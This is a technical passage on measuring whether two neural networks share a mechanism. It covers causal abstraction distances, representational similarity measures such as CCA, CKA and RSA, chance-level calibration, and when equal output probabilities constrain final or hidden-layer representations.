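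This distance may be too strict, because one strange intervention can determine the result. Beckers and colleagues give the example of setting a room to 70°F by superheating one corner and freezing the rest. The average temperature is right, but people who turn up a thermostat don't intend this. Beckers and colleagues therefore also define a version that weights detailed interventions by how likely they are. Geiger and colleagues likewise score approximate abstraction over a probability distribution of interventions.

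An assessor could use d_max, or an averaged version, inside the Hausdorff distance. But similar activations would then be weak evidence about the resulting distance, since P and Q have identical activations and are far apart under d_max. Sun and Toneva's bounds require that most of what d measures be recoverable from the networks' representations. Their choice of d makes such bounds possible, but it also means that two implementations at distance zero can respond differently to the same patch.

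### When equivalent interpretations translate into each other

A more direct way to compare two interpretations is to test whether each is a causal abstraction of the other. Sun and Toneva's Proposition F.4 shows that mutual abstraction implies equivalence, meaning that the two interpretations have the same set of implementations. Proposition F.5 shows the converse.

By Proposition F.4, mentioned earlier, A₁ and A₂ have the same set of implementations if they abstract each other and translating a permitted alignment from either one to the other always gives a permitted alignment. If a circuit implements A₁, it has a permitted alignment with A₁. Combining that alignment with the translation from A₁ to A₂ gives a permitted alignment with A₂, so the circuit also implements A₂. The same argument works in reverse, so the distance between the two sets is zero.

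An algorithm that uses True and False is equivalent to a copy that uses 1 and 0. The two formulas for XOR that Méloux and colleagues tested are not equivalent, because neither abstracts the other, even though both give the same answers. The first formula, "a or b, but not both", has the intermediate variables "a or b" and "a and b". When only one input is true, these variables have the same values whichever input it is, so they can't be used to recover "a without b", which the other formula needs. The second formula's variables, "a without b" and "b without a", are both false when a and b are both true and also when both are false, so they can't be used to recover "a and b".

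The proof of Proposition F.4 does not account for how output errors add up. If a circuit is within η of interpretation A₁, and A₁ is within η of interpretation A₂, the circuit may be up to 2η from A₂ and so fall outside A₂'s set of implementations. The proof works as written if A₁ and A₂ give exactly the same outputs.

Proposition F.5 needs more conditions to go from distance zero to mutual abstraction:

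- Both sets of implementations are closed, meaning that each contains every circuit its members come arbitrarily close to.
- For each interpretation, some permitted alignment has a section, which is a rule that takes each variable of the interpretation back to a group of circuit variables that the alignment translates into it.
- Going from the circuit to A₁, back to the circuit through the section, and on to A₂ gives a permitted alignment to A₂. The same must hold with A₁ and A₂ swapped.

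The last condition comes close to assuming the conclusion, because it requires A₂'s variables to be recoverable from A₁'s. The left-first and right-first interpretations fail it because X and the answer together do not determine Y. On the inputs 1, 0, 0 and 0, 1, 0, both X and the answer equal 1, but Y is 0 for the first input and 1 for the second.

The first condition requires a closed set, which must include every circuit at distance zero from any of its members. A closed set that contains P must therefore also contain Q. With alignments to whole units, the left-first set contains P but not Q, so it is not closed and Proposition F.5 does not apply. The proposition applies only to sets of implementations that include both or neither of any two circuits with the same activations. With the first layer frozen, the left-first and right-first interpretations are at distance zero, but neither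 abstracts the other, so the converse fails without such conditions.

Bauer and colleagues found much the same pattern for software. They define a direct distance, which matches two specifications step by step, and prove that it is never smaller than the distance between the sets of systems that implement them. The two distances are equal if the specification being matched against is deterministic, meaning that each action from a given state has at most one possible continuation. Otherwise, the distance between the sets can be zero while the direct distance is infinite. They also prove that no algorithm can compute the distance between the sets in polynomial time in every case. This result applies to their specifications, not to neural networks, but it suggests that comparing full sets of implementations exactly is unrealistic.

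### Putting two architectures on one set of variables

The definition of d_interp requires both sets of implementations to use the same variables. Two transformers usually have different numbers of layers and heads, so one can't subtract their activations variable by variable.

Sun and Toneva deal with this by choosing one model's circuit and expressing both interpretations on it. If they choose the first model's variables V₁, they extend the alignment class for A₂ to include maps from V₁ to A₂'s variables. The set for A₂ then contains every way the first architecture, with different functions, could carry out the second model's interpretation. The second model's own circuit is not in this set because its variables are not V₁.

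The answer can depend on the choice of circuit. Suppose the first model has one hidden unit, the second has two, and A₂ has two intermediate variables. If each variable needs its own hidden unit, A₂ has no implementation on the first model's variables, so the distance is undefined there, while the second model may have room for both interpretations. Even when both choices work, the distances are on different scales, so a model that stores the same quantities at ten times the scale gives ten times the distance.

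Sun and Toneva advise choosing the circuit with the least compression that has at least one implementation of each interpretation, because compression on the chosen circuit loosens their upper bound. They also mention choosing the circuit whose distance is easiest to compute. These preferences can conflict with the need for an implementation of both interpretations. A small model has fewer spare components and so probably less compression, but it is also more likely to be too small to implement the larger model's interpretation. Sun and Toneva assume that a suitable implementation exists when they prove the upper bound, but someone who has not interpreted the larger model cannot check this directly.

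## Choosing a measure of representational similarity

An assessor can score the similarity of two networks' activations in many ways. If the networks encode the same quantities at different scales, or mix them differently across units, some measures give a perfect score and others a poor one.

All the measures compare two tables of activations, X and Y, which we record by running both networks on the same n inputs. Each table has one row per input and one column per unit, so the tables can have different numbers of columns. We subtract each column's average from its entries. In the formulas below, ‖X‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of X, and Xᵀ is X with its rows and columns swapped.

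We can test similarity measures on networks P and R from earlier. Both compute (a+b)+c in the same way, but their first layers differ in one unit, which holds b+c in P and the product ab in R. If a, b and c can each be 1 or −1, there are only eight inputs, so we can calculate every score exactly.

### Five common measures

**Linear regression** predicts each unit of Y from a weighted sum of the units of X:

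R² = 1 − min over B of ‖Y − XB‖² / ‖Y‖²

A high score means that a linear readout of X can reproduce most of the variation in Y. The score depends on the direction of prediction. R's first layer predicts P's perfectly, because b+c is the sum of two of R's units. P's first layer predicts R's with a score (R²) of 5/6, because the product ab makes up one sixth of the variance in R's layer and is uncorrelated with everything in P. Any reversible linear mixing of X's units leaves the score unchanged, but for Y this holds only for rotating the layer or rescaling it as a whole.

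**Canonical correlation analysis (CCA)** finds the weighted sum of X's units and the weighted sum of Y's units that correlate best with each other. It then looks for further pairs that are uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and averages the correlations:

CCA = (ρ₁ + … + ρₖ) / k

Reversible linear mixing of either layer doesn't change the CCA score. P and R score 1 because R's layer contains all three of P's independent dimensions, and R's extra dimension, which has no match in P, isn't counted. A high score means the two layers share linearly readable quantities, but those quantities may account for much of the variance in one network and very little in the other. Two variants partly correct for this. SVCCA first discards directions with little variance, and PWCCA gives more weight to the correlations that account for more of X.

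**Procrustes distance** allows only rotations and reflections, written W here:

min over W of ‖Y − XW‖

If one table has fewer columns than the other, we add columns of zeros until they match. Researchers often divide each table by its norm first, so that overall scale doesn't matter. A small distance then means that the inputs form nearly the same shape in both networks.

**Centred kernel alignment (CKA)** compares inputs in pairs. For each network, we take the inner product of every two rows, which gives an n-by-n table, and CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two tables. In its linear form this equals

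CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

Rotating or uniformly rescaling either network's activations does not change the score. A high score means that inputs with similar activations in one network also have similar activations in the other, though the directions with the most variance dominate the score.

**Representational similarity analysis (RSA)**, which comes from neuroscience, also works on pairs of inputs. For each pair, it computes 1 minus the Pearson correlation between the two activation patterns within each network, and it then correlates the two networks' lists of results. A high score means much the same as a high CKA, and *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (Wu, Saha and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof that the two measures are equivalent with suitable centring. The paper also describes RSA as unaffected by rotation. That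 is exactly true for distances or cosines, but only approximately true for Pearson correlations, because they subtract each input's average across units, which a rotation can change.

| Measure | Changes that leave it the same | P against R |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | Reversible linear mixing of X; rotation or overall scaling of Y | 0.83 predicting R, 1 predicting P |
| CCA | Reversible linear mixing of X or Y | 1 |
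| Procrustes distance, after scaling | Rotation, overall scaling | 0.47 (0 is a perfect match) |
| CKA | Rotation, overall scaling | 0.88 |
| RSA | Rescaling of any input's pattern; rotation, approximately | 0.74 |

P and R share a mechanism, but CCA is the only measure that gives them a perfect score in both directions. P and Q get a perfect score on every measure, even though their mechanisms differ under whole-unit alignments.

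It seems sensible to choose a measure that permits the same transformations as the alignments. If an alignment can spread a variable over many units, a measure that penalises linear mixing will count differences that the alignment allows. If variables must correspond to whole units, linear regression is too permissive. Soft matching, which Wu and colleagues also tested, is a closer fit because it pairs individual units as nearly one-to-one as the layers' widths allow.

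### Sun and Toneva's representation distance

Sun and Toneva use a version of linear regression with a limit on the map. Let H₁ and H₂ be the two models' activations as functions of the input, with all of a model's layers joined into one long vector. The representation distance is

d_repr(H₁, H₂) = max( inf over ‖A‖ ≤ 1 of ‖AH₁ − H₂‖, inf over ‖B‖ ≤ 1 of ‖H₁ − BH₂‖ )

A and B are linear maps, and ‖A‖ ≤ 1 means that A never makes a vector longer. The distance is the larger of the two prediction errors, so two models are not close if one contains the other's activations along with much else.

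The limit is there because Sun and Toneva's proofs use the triangle inequality, which can fail without it. The inequality says that the distance from the first model to the third is at most the distance from the first to the second plus that from the second to the third. Suppose that x and y are uncorrelated quantities of size 1, and that the first model holds only x, the second holds x and y/100, and the third holds x and y. Without the limit, the first two models are 0.01 apart, and the last two are 0 apart because a map can multiply y/100 by 100. But the first and third are 1 apart, since nothing in the first predicts y. With the limit, the last two models are 0.99 apart, and the inequality holds.

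The limit also makes the distance depend on scale. If H₂ = 10H₁, CKA is 1, but the distance is 9‖H₁‖. A permitted map can predict H₁ from H₂ exactly by dividing by ten, but the best permitted map from H₁ to H₂ leaves H₁ unchanged, which gives an error of ‖10H₁ − H₁‖ = 9‖H₁‖.

With errors averaged over the eight inputs as a root mean square, ‖H₁‖ for P's first layer is √7, or about 2.6. A copy of P with activations ten times larger is therefore at distance 9√7, or about 23.8, from P, while R is at a distance between 1 and 1.41. The rescaled copy is more than sixteen times as far from P as R is, even though the copy holds exactly the same quantities as P and R has a different unit.

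This sensitivity matters for transformers because most of them normalise the residual stream at the input to each layer, so the stream's overall scale can differ between two models without affecting what they compute. One remedy is to divide each model's activations by their overall size before comparing them. Sun and Toneva's bounds then apply to the rescaled activations, so every other quantity in the bounds has to use the same scale.

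The distance d_repr is zero only if every pair of inputs is equally far apart in H₁ and H₂. When it is zero, A turns H₁ into H₂ without lengthening anything, so no two inputs are further apart in H₂ than in H₁, and B gives the same result in the other direction. With ordinary Euclidean lengths, one model's activations must therefore be a rotation or reflection of the other's, possibly with extra columns of zeros. This is stricter than Sun and Toneva's description of the distance as a test of whether one representation can be linearly transformed into the other. The distance is closer to an unscaled Procrustes distance than to ordinary regression, which measures something else because it lets the maps lengthen vectors.

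Joining the layers removes the need to decide which layer of a 12-layer model corresponds to which layer of a 32-layer model. But the map can then predict a late layer of one model from an early layer of the other, so two models that compute the same quantities in a different order can still have a distance of zero.

Sun and Toneva chose linear maps because regression takes little compute and there is evidence that language models encode many concepts linearly. For non-linear encodings, they suggest applying a fixed non-linear function to the activations first, or replacing the linear map with a kernel, a function that scores the similarity of two inputs.

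### What similar representations let us decode

Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, ask what follows when two representations match. They use conditional mutual information: I(A; B | C) is how much B reveals about A to someone who already knows C. Let Z₁ and Z₂ be two representations of an input X, and let Y be the right answer on some task. They define two kinds of similarity:

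- Z₁ and Z₂ are functionally similar for Y if I(Z₂; Y | Z₁) = I(Z₁; Y | Z₂) = 0.
- Z₁ and Z₂ are representationally similar if I(X; Z₂ | Z₁) = I(X; Z₁ | Z₂) = 0.

The second kind implies the first for every task whose answer is determined by the input. If Z₂ contains no information about the input beyond what Z₁ contains, it also contains no further information about any function of the input. The reverse doesn't hold, because two networks can both keep the answer but discard different details. By the same argument, similarity on a detailed task, such as naming a dog's breed, implies similarity on a coarser one, such as recognising a dog.

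These definitions need a restriction when applied to transformers. Sutter and colleagues proved that a transformer with random weights almost surely gives different inputs different activations. Its activations therefore determine the input, so without a restriction, any two such transformers count as representationally similar, whatever they compute.

Almudévar and Ortega therefore also define both kinds of similarity relative to a family of permitted maps, such as linear ones. They call what these maps can extract "usable information". Under a standard assumption about the errors, representational similarity becomes the R² of the best permitted map. They compute this in both directions and use the lower value as the score. Permitting more maps never lowers the score. P and R score 0.83 with linear maps and 1 if the maps can also multiply units together.

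The implication still holds under the restriction if applying two permitted maps in succession gives another permitted map, but only when the match is perfect. A near-perfect score guarantees much less. Suppose R stored the product ab at one tenth of its size. The R² for predicting R from P would rise to 0.998, but a linear readout of P would still explain none of the variation in ab, even though R has a unit for it.

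Almudévar and Ortega compared 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 image classifiers, none of which were transformers. They tested functional similarity with model stitching, which feeds one network's activations through a trained map into the rest of another network. As representational similarity approached 1, so did the chance that the stitched network kept at least 95% of the original accuracy. Many pairs with low representational similarity also kept their accuracy, as the theory allows. In MLPs, the only networks where they checked this, CKA and RSA closely followed the score for rotation and scaling (R² of 0.94 and 0.91), and SVCCA followed it less closely (0.65).

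The theory concerns what an ideal readout could decode from the activations, and it does not require the networks' own output layers to agree. P and Q satisfy both definitions perfectly for every task, although their outputs depend on different units.

### Different measures, different verdicts

Wu and colleagues compared several measures on the same 35 image models, all trained on ImageNet-1k and grouped into families by architecture and training method. A measure did well if it gave higher scores to pairs of models within a family than to pairs from different families. They expressed the gap as d′, the difference between the two average scores divided by their typical spread. RSA reached 3.95, CKA 3.91 and soft matching 3.59, while linear regression separated the families less well. Recordings from different regions of the human visual cortex showed a similar pattern.

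Separating model families well doesn't make RSA the best measure for comparing mechanisms. The families reflect how people built and trained the models, and two models with different architectures can still use the same algorithm. Linear regression may separate families poorly because it is insensitive to differences unrelated to the algorithm. Wu and colleagues also combined the measures into a single score that separated the families more sharply, but that doesn't make the score better for comparing mechanisms either.

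Measures can disagree widely because they weight variance differently. Suppose two layers each have ten uncorrelated units, one with variance 100 and nine with variance 1. The high-variance unit is identical in both layers, and the low-variance units are unrelated. CKA is then 0.999, R² is 0.92, and the average canonical correlation is 0.10. CKA is misleading if the algorithm's variables are in the low-variance units, while the average canonical correlation is misleading if those units are noise. An assessor who doesn't know which is the case should report more than one measure.

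### Layers, tokens and inputs

Comparing transformers also requires choosing which token positions to use. In their comparison with the part-of-speech circuit, Sun and Toneva used activations at the last token, where the model makes its prediction. Other researchers average over all the tokens in a text, which gives a more stable summary but can hide a quantity that the network represents at only one position. If two models split the same text into different tokens, their positions don't correspond one-to-one. The last position is usually still comparable, because both models have read the whole text by then.

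The number of inputs matters even more. If we shuffle Y's rows, so that X and Y have nothing to do with each other, ordinary regression fitted and scored on the same inputs has an average R² of

r / (n − 1)

where r is the number of independent dimensions in X. One layer of the smallest GPT-2 holds 768 numbers per token. With 200 sentences and one position from each, regression can fit anything perfectly, and CCA has the same problem. With 2,000 sentences, the R² expected by chance is still 0.38.

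Sun and Toneva's limit on the map reduces overfitting but doesn't prevent it. They used 200 sentences for indirect-object identification, and joining the twelve layers of that GPT-2 model gives 9,216 numbers per sentence. If two tables of independent random numbers each have 200 rows of that length, a map within the limit can reproduce one table from the other with an error of at most about a quarter of the table's size. Real activations vary less evenly than random numbers, so the error for a trained model would differ.

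The standard solution is to fit the map on some inputs and measure its error on others. Wu and colleagues split their inputs into five parts, held out each part in turn, fitted the map on the other four, and averaged the five held-out scores. If the inputs are sentences built from templates, the held-out sentences should use both new names and new templates. Sutter and colleagues used new names in their stricter test.

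### Scores expected by chance

CKA and RSA involve no fitted map, but unrelated activations can still score well above zero. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give the exact average of linear CKA when someone pairs the inputs at random:

chance CKA = √(D_X · D_Y) / (n − 1)

D is a layer's effective dimension, which is high when many directions have similar variance and close to 1 when one direction has most of the variance. If D is 100 for both layers, chance CKA is about 0.5 with 200 inputs and 0.05 with 2,000. For P and R, chance CKA is 0.38 with eight inputs, which makes their score of 0.88 less impressive. A debiased version of CKA has a chance level of zero.

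Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, propose a correction that works for any measure. They shuffle the rows of one table many times and recompute the score each time. They then take a threshold τ that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed, and rescale the original score s:

calibrated score = max( (s − τ) / (s_max − τ), 0 )

Here s_max is the highest possible score, usually 1. A raw score of 0.6 with a threshold of 0.5 then becomes 0.2. The shuffling assumes that the inputs are interchangeable, so if several rows come from the same sentence or template, it has to preserve those groups.

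Searching over layers also inflates similarity scores. Many studies compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer models require 144 comparisons and two 32-layer models require 1,024, so deeper models get higher maximum scores by chance. Gröger and colleagues correct for this by repeating the whole search on each shuffled dataset.

Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. The hypothesis is that as models become more capable, their representations converge on a common model of reality, even when one model processes images and the other text. Gröger and colleagues compared 204 pairs of vision and language models on 1,024 captioned images. Before the correction, the CKA between the two models in a pair had a correlation of 0.86 with the language model's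 capability. After the correction, this fell to 0.45. The share of each input's ten nearest neighbours that was shared by both models had a correlation with capability of about 0.85 before and after. They concluded that models converge on which inputs are neighbours but not on the distances between them, and called this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

Shi and colleagues think the calibration itself may have removed the CKA trend. Suppose the best-matching pair of layers scores 0.6 and has a chance level of 0.1, while another pair has a chance level of 0.5. Repeating the search on shuffled data picks out the second pair and gives a threshold near 0.5. The best pair's calibrated score is then about 0.2, but it would be about 0.56 if calibrated against that pair's own chance level. In the LLaMA-1 family of language models, this kind of calibration changed the correlation between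 CKA and model size from 0.68 to −0.85. The trend kept its direction when Shi and colleagues calibrated CKA at layers fixed in advance, either halfway through the model or at the end. They regard global convergence as an open question.

The chance level of neighbour overlap is only k/(n − 1) for k neighbours among n inputs, or about 1% here. But adding inputs while keeping k fixed changes what the overlap measures, because the ten nearest neighbours among a million inputs are much closer than the ten nearest among a thousand. Shi and colleagues argue that this explains at least part of a sharp drop in overlap that another group found on larger datasets. Stretching all of one network's distances without changing their order leaves neighbour overlap the same but can bring CKA close to zero.

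Someone comparing two transformers can avoid the dispute about searching across layers by choosing the layers before looking at any scores. A shuffled baseline is still very easy to beat, because it only tests whether the two sets of activations are related at all, and they nearly always are when both networks read the same text. Even two wide networks with random weights would usually beat it, because random layers roughly preserve which inputs are similar. A random-weight copy of one of the models is a more demanding baseline, as is a model known to solve the same task by a different algorithm.

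## When equal outputs fix the representations

People usually ask whether two models share a mechanism after noticing that the models behave alike. Equal behaviour can force some activations to match, however each model computes its answers. Such a match adds no evidence of a shared mechanism beyond the behaviour already observed, so an assessor needs to know which layers are affected and how close the outputs must be to force a match.

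### Exactly equal probabilities

A language model computes its next-token probabilities from two sets of vectors. The embedding f(x) is the model's final vector for the text x, and the unembedding g(y) is a fixed vector for each possible next token y. The model takes the dot product of f(x) with every g(y), which gives scores called logits, and converts these into probabilities:

p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ over y′ of exp(f(x)·g(y′))

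Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved that if two models of this form give exactly the same probabilities, their embeddings agree up to an invertible linear map. The result covers GPT-2, GPT-3 and many image classifiers, where y is a class instead of a token. The proof requires the unembeddings to meet a condition.

Pick a reference token y₀ and any other token yᵢ. Both probabilities have the same denominator, so it cancels when we divide one by the other:

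log [ p(yᵢ | x) / p(y₀ | x) ] = f(x)·(g(yᵢ) − g(y₀))

A second model with the same probabilities has the same left-hand side, so its own f′ and g′ must give the same right-hand side. Suppose each embedding has M numbers. We choose M tokens besides y₀ and make the differences g(yᵢ) − g(y₀) the columns of a square matrix L. We build L′ from the second model in the same way. Then

Lᵀf(x) = L′ᵀf′(x), and therefore f(x) = A f′(x), where A = (Lᵀ)⁻¹L′ᵀ.

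The matrix A contains only unembeddings, so the same A works for every input.

The last step requires L and L′ to be invertible, which Roeder and colleagues call the diversity condition. At least M+1 tokens must have unembeddings that differ in M independent directions. Language models usually meet this condition easily. The smallest version of GPT-2, for example, has about 50,000 tokens and 768-number embeddings. A classifier with ten classes and a 512-number embedding fails the condition, because ten classes give at most nine independent differences.

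When the theorem applies, a perfect CCA score at the final layer adds nothing to what we know from the outputs. CKA, RSA and Sun and Toneva's representation distance can still show a difference, because A may stretch some directions more than others.

The theorem applies less often than it may seem to. On indirect-object identification, an assessor might compare only the difference between the two names' scores. If that difference is the same in both models, it gives one equation per input and leaves the other 767 dimensions of the smallest GPT-2's embedding undetermined. Models of different widths also can't have exactly equal probabilities if both are diverse in their embeddings and unembeddings. Once we subtract a reference input and a reference token, such a model's table of log-probability ratios has rank M, the model's width, so models of different widths can't have the same table.

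Roeder and colleagues also tested how close trained models come to this ideal. They trained two networks with two-dimensional embeddings on an artificial 18-class problem, and the average canonical correlation between them reached its maximum after about 4,000 training steps. In a second experiment, networks learned to match the top and bottom patches of small photographs. Their embeddings became more linearly similar with more training data and as the hidden layers widened from 64 to 8,192 units.

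They then compared four sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences, using SVCCA at the last layer and at three earlier ones. Correlations between the models were much higher at the last layer than at the earlier ones. The theorem doesn't cover these models, because they differ in width and don't give identical probabilities. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if the outputs constrain the last layer most. A high score at the last layer is therefore the least surprising kind of match between two language models.

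### Nearly equal probabilities

No two separately trained models give exactly equal probabilities, so we need to know what happens when they are only close. The usual measure of closeness is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which we average over inputs:

KL(p, p′) = Σ over y of p(y | x) · log [ p(y | x) / p′(y | x) ]

Each term is weighted by p(y | x), so a disagreement about a very unlikely token barely counts. But the proof above uses the ratios of M+1 tokens, most of which are unlikely on any given input.

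In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) used this gap to prove that the KL divergence between two models can be arbitrarily small even when no linear map relates their embeddings. In their construction, all unembeddings have the same length ρ, and each input's embedding is closest in angle to the unembedding of its correct label. To make the second model, they swap some of the unembeddings and move the embeddings with them, so that each input keeps the same angle to its own label. As ρ grows, both models assign a probability close to 1 to the same label, and the KL divergence goes to zero.

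A two-dimensional case with four labels shows why no linear map can turn one model's representations into the other's. In the first model, the unembeddings for cat, dog, car and ship point east, north, west and south. The second model swaps the directions of car and ship, so car points south and ship points west. A linear map that keeps cat east and dog north leaves every vector unchanged, so it can't move car from west to south. If there is one input per label, with an embedding of length 1 in that label's direction, the best linear prediction of one model's embeddings from the other's has an R² of 0.5, whatever the value of ρ.

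With ρ = 10, the KL divergence between these two models is only 0.00045. On the cat image, both models give cat a probability of about 0.9999. The first model gives ship about 22,000 times the probability of car, and the second reverses this ratio. This is an enormous disagreement, but it concerns labels to which both models assign very little probability.

Nielsen and colleagues simulated pairs of this kind with a more thorough rearrangement of the labels:

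| Length ρ of the unembeddings | KL divergence | Average canonical correlation | Log-likelihood variance distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8866 | 0.0006 | 1.3176 |
| 9 | 0.0369 | 0.0004 | 1.3171 |
| 18 | 0.0001 | 0.0010 | 1.3172 |

The KL divergence falls by almost four orders of magnitude while the embeddings remain unrelated. The alternative distance proposed in the paper, shown in the last column, does not shrink. The paper also proves that two such models can both reach a training loss arbitrarily close to zero if each input has only one correct label, so good performance doesn't guarantee similar embeddings either.

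To look for this in practice, they trained image classifiers with two-number embeddings on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The cluster of truck images lay between automobiles and ships in one training run, and between automobiles and horses in another. The two models had similar test losses, 1.19 and 1.18, but an average canonical correlation of only 0.55. This supports the claim about performance better than the claim about KL divergence, because the divergence between the models was not small, at about 1.1. A two-number embedding also leaves little room for ten clusters, which probably makes rearrangements more common than in a wide model.

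### A distance that gives a guarantee

Nielsen and colleagues' alternative, the log-likelihood variance distance, compares log-probabilities without weighting them by probability. They first measure how much each label's log-probability varies relative to the reference label:

ψ(y; p) = standard deviation over inputs of [ log p(y | x) − log p(y₀ | x) ]

They use this to put the two models on a common scale, and calculate, for each label y,

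standard deviation over inputs of [ log p(y | x) / ψ(y; p) − log p′(y | x) / ψ(y; p′) ]

They do the same with y₀ in place of y inside the two logarithms, and take the largest result over all the labels they use. A second term swaps the roles of inputs and labels. Two more terms, with a very small weight, compare the scales, which makes the distance a proper metric. The distance is the largest of the four terms.

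If this distance is at most ε, they prove that the embeddings differ by at most 2Mε on a scale from 0 to 1. To measure this difference, they multiply the embeddings by Lᵀ and L′ᵀ, standardise each coordinate, average the covariances between the best-matching directions, and subtract the average from 1. They bound the difference between the unembeddings in a similar way.

The bound is informative only if ε is below 1/(2M), where M is the number of values in each embedding. For two-value embeddings the threshold is 0.25, but the two CIFAR-10 models were about 1.55 apart. For GPT-2's 768-value embeddings it would be about 0.00065. The theorem also requires the diversity condition to hold for a set that includes every label but one, which is hard to meet with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. Nielsen and colleagues accept that the bound is loose.

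Their synthetic experiment suggests that the relationship holds even where the bound is too loose to imply anything. They trained small networks to classify points in a plane into 4, 6, 10 or 18 classes, with hidden layers of 16 to 256 units and twenty random starts for each width, and kept the networks with an accuracy above 90%. Wider networks were closer to each other in log-likelihood variance distance and had more similar embeddings, and both quantities varied less from pair to pair.

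In a follow-up, *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026) replace this distance with one based on differences between logits. They prove that the new distance also bounds how far the embeddings are from a linear match. If no probability is too close to zero, a small KL divergence implies a small logit distance, but this bound is too loose to be useful in practice.

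This problem matters in practice for distillation, in which developers train a student model to reproduce a teacher's outputs. In experiments on synthetic data and images, students trained to minimize KL divergence could match the teacher's predictions but lose concepts that a linear probe could read from the teacher's embeddings. Students trained to minimize logit distance preserved more of these concepts. An assessor therefore can't assume that a distilled model has the same representations as its teacher, even at the final layer.

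If two models are close in KL divergence, a match between their final embeddings gives us new information, but only about their behaviour. Under the diversity condition, the embedding is a linear function of the log-probability ratios, so a linear match means that the two models also agree about unlikely tokens. Anyone with access to the logits could check this agreement without comparing activations.

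### Hidden layers are much freer

Equal outputs say much less about earlier layers. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out exactly how much less for the simplest network with a hidden layer. It multiplies the input x by a matrix W₁ to get the hidden activations, h = W₁x, and multiplies those by W₂ to get the output. There is no non-linear step. For any invertible matrix G,

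W₂W₁ = (W₂G⁻¹)(GW₁)

The network on the right has hidden activations Gh instead of h, but it gives the same output as the one on the left for every input. Since G can be any invertible matrix, it can rotate the hidden layer, stretch it, or spread one unit's activation across all the others. This can change CKA and RSA scores a great deal, but it doesn't change CCA scores.

CCA scores can change too if the hidden layer has more units than the task requires. The output then doesn't depend on some directions in the hidden layer, so two networks with equal outputs may represent quite different things along those directions, as P and R do in their fifth units. The theorem by Roeder and colleagues excludes this case, because its diversity condition ensures that the output depends on every direction of the final embedding.

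Braun and colleagues sort the networks that reach the lowest possible training error into four overlapping families. In the table, X holds the training inputs, one per column, and ‖·‖² is the sum of a matrix's squared entries.

| Family | Quantity it minimises, besides training error | Hidden activations on the training inputs |
|---|---|---|
| General linear solutions | None | Almost arbitrary |
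| Least-squares solutions | ‖W₂W₁‖² | Almost arbitrary |
| Minimum representation-norm solutions | ‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖² | Unique up to rotation or reflection |
| Minimum weight-norm solutions | ‖W₁‖² + ‖W₂‖² | Unique up to rotation or reflection |

They call the representations in the first two families task-agnostic, because the similarities between inputs depend on the network's particular weights. In the last two families, which they call task-specific, the training data alone determine those similarities.

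To show how free the first two families are, they took a network that had learned the positions of items in a hierarchy and chose weights that arranged the items' hidden activations in the shape of an elephant. The outputs stayed correct. They also took a non-linear network of 1,024 hidden units trained on handwritten digits and changed its weights until the hidden activations for 1,024 images formed a picture of two elephants. The network still assigned every training image to the same class as before.

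Conversely, changing W₂ while keeping W₁ fixed leaves the hidden activations exactly the same but changes the function the network computes.

Braun and colleagues then examined how this affects two common measures. They varied the weights at random within each family, keeping the training outputs fixed, and compared the hidden layers of pairs of networks that computed either the same function or different ones. The R² from linear regression was only slightly higher on average for pairs with the same function, and it depended mainly on which families the networks came from. Task-agnostic networks predicted others well even when the functions differed, because their hidden layers held more information about the input. Task-specific networks predicted task-agnostic ones poorly even when the functions were the same.

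RSA scores drifted unpredictably when either network was task-agnostic, even though its behaviour didn't change. The scores were stable when both networks were task-specific. Even then, a minimum representation-norm network and a minimum weight-norm network that computed the same function didn't match perfectly, because the two families arrange the inputs differently.

### Why noise in the weights restores the link

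These results make it seem surprising that separately trained networks ever have similar hidden layers. Braun and colleagues looked for an advantage unique to task-specific networks and found that they tolerate small random errors in their weights better than other networks do.

A network with one input, one hidden unit and one output is enough to show the effect. Suppose it has to output 4x, so its two weights must satisfy w₂w₁ = 4, and suppose the average of x² is 1. If we add independent noise with variance σ² to each weight, the average squared error rises by

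σ²(w₁² + w₂²) + σ⁴

The first term is 8σ² when w₁ = w₂ = 2 and 64.25σ² when w₁ = 8 and w₂ = 0.5, although the two networks compute the same function. Noise in the input adds 16σ² to the error of both networks, because it is multiplied by w₂w₁, which is 4 in each.

In larger networks with suitably scaled noise in the two layers, the extra error from noisy weights depends on ‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖². Minimum representation-norm solutions are therefore more robust to this noise than any others. Their hidden layers can't keep irrelevant information, because noise in an output weight that should be zero would let that information leak into the output. Robustness to input noise requires only a least-squares solution, whose hidden layer can be almost arbitrary. Braun and colleagues prove that good performance on new data doesn't narrow down the hidden layer either.

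The formulas that Braun and colleagues derive imply that if two minimum representation-norm solutions have the same training data and the same number of hidden units, a single rotation converts both the hidden activations and the output weights of one network into those of the other. On the training inputs, the networks then differ only in their choice of axes. An assessor who requires variables to correspond to whole units could still find a difference, because the rotation may mix the units.

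They also tested non-linear networks, for which nobody has a complete description of the solutions. Starting from eight networks trained on handwritten digits, they rescaled some units, duplicated others, or added units that don't affect the output, without changing what the network computes. The altered networks lost accuracy faster than the originals when the researchers added noise to the weights. Duplicating units did less harm than the other changes because the noise partly averages out across the copies.

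Braun and colleagues suggest that training methods which favour small weights, such as weight decay, may push networks towards task-specific solutions. Weight decay penalises large weights and is common in training language models. If this also holds for transformers, two models with the same outputs could have similar hidden layers partly because their developers trained them in similar ways. But their proofs cover only two-layer linear networks, and a transformer has far more ways to compute the same outputs.

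### The circuit behind the final embedding

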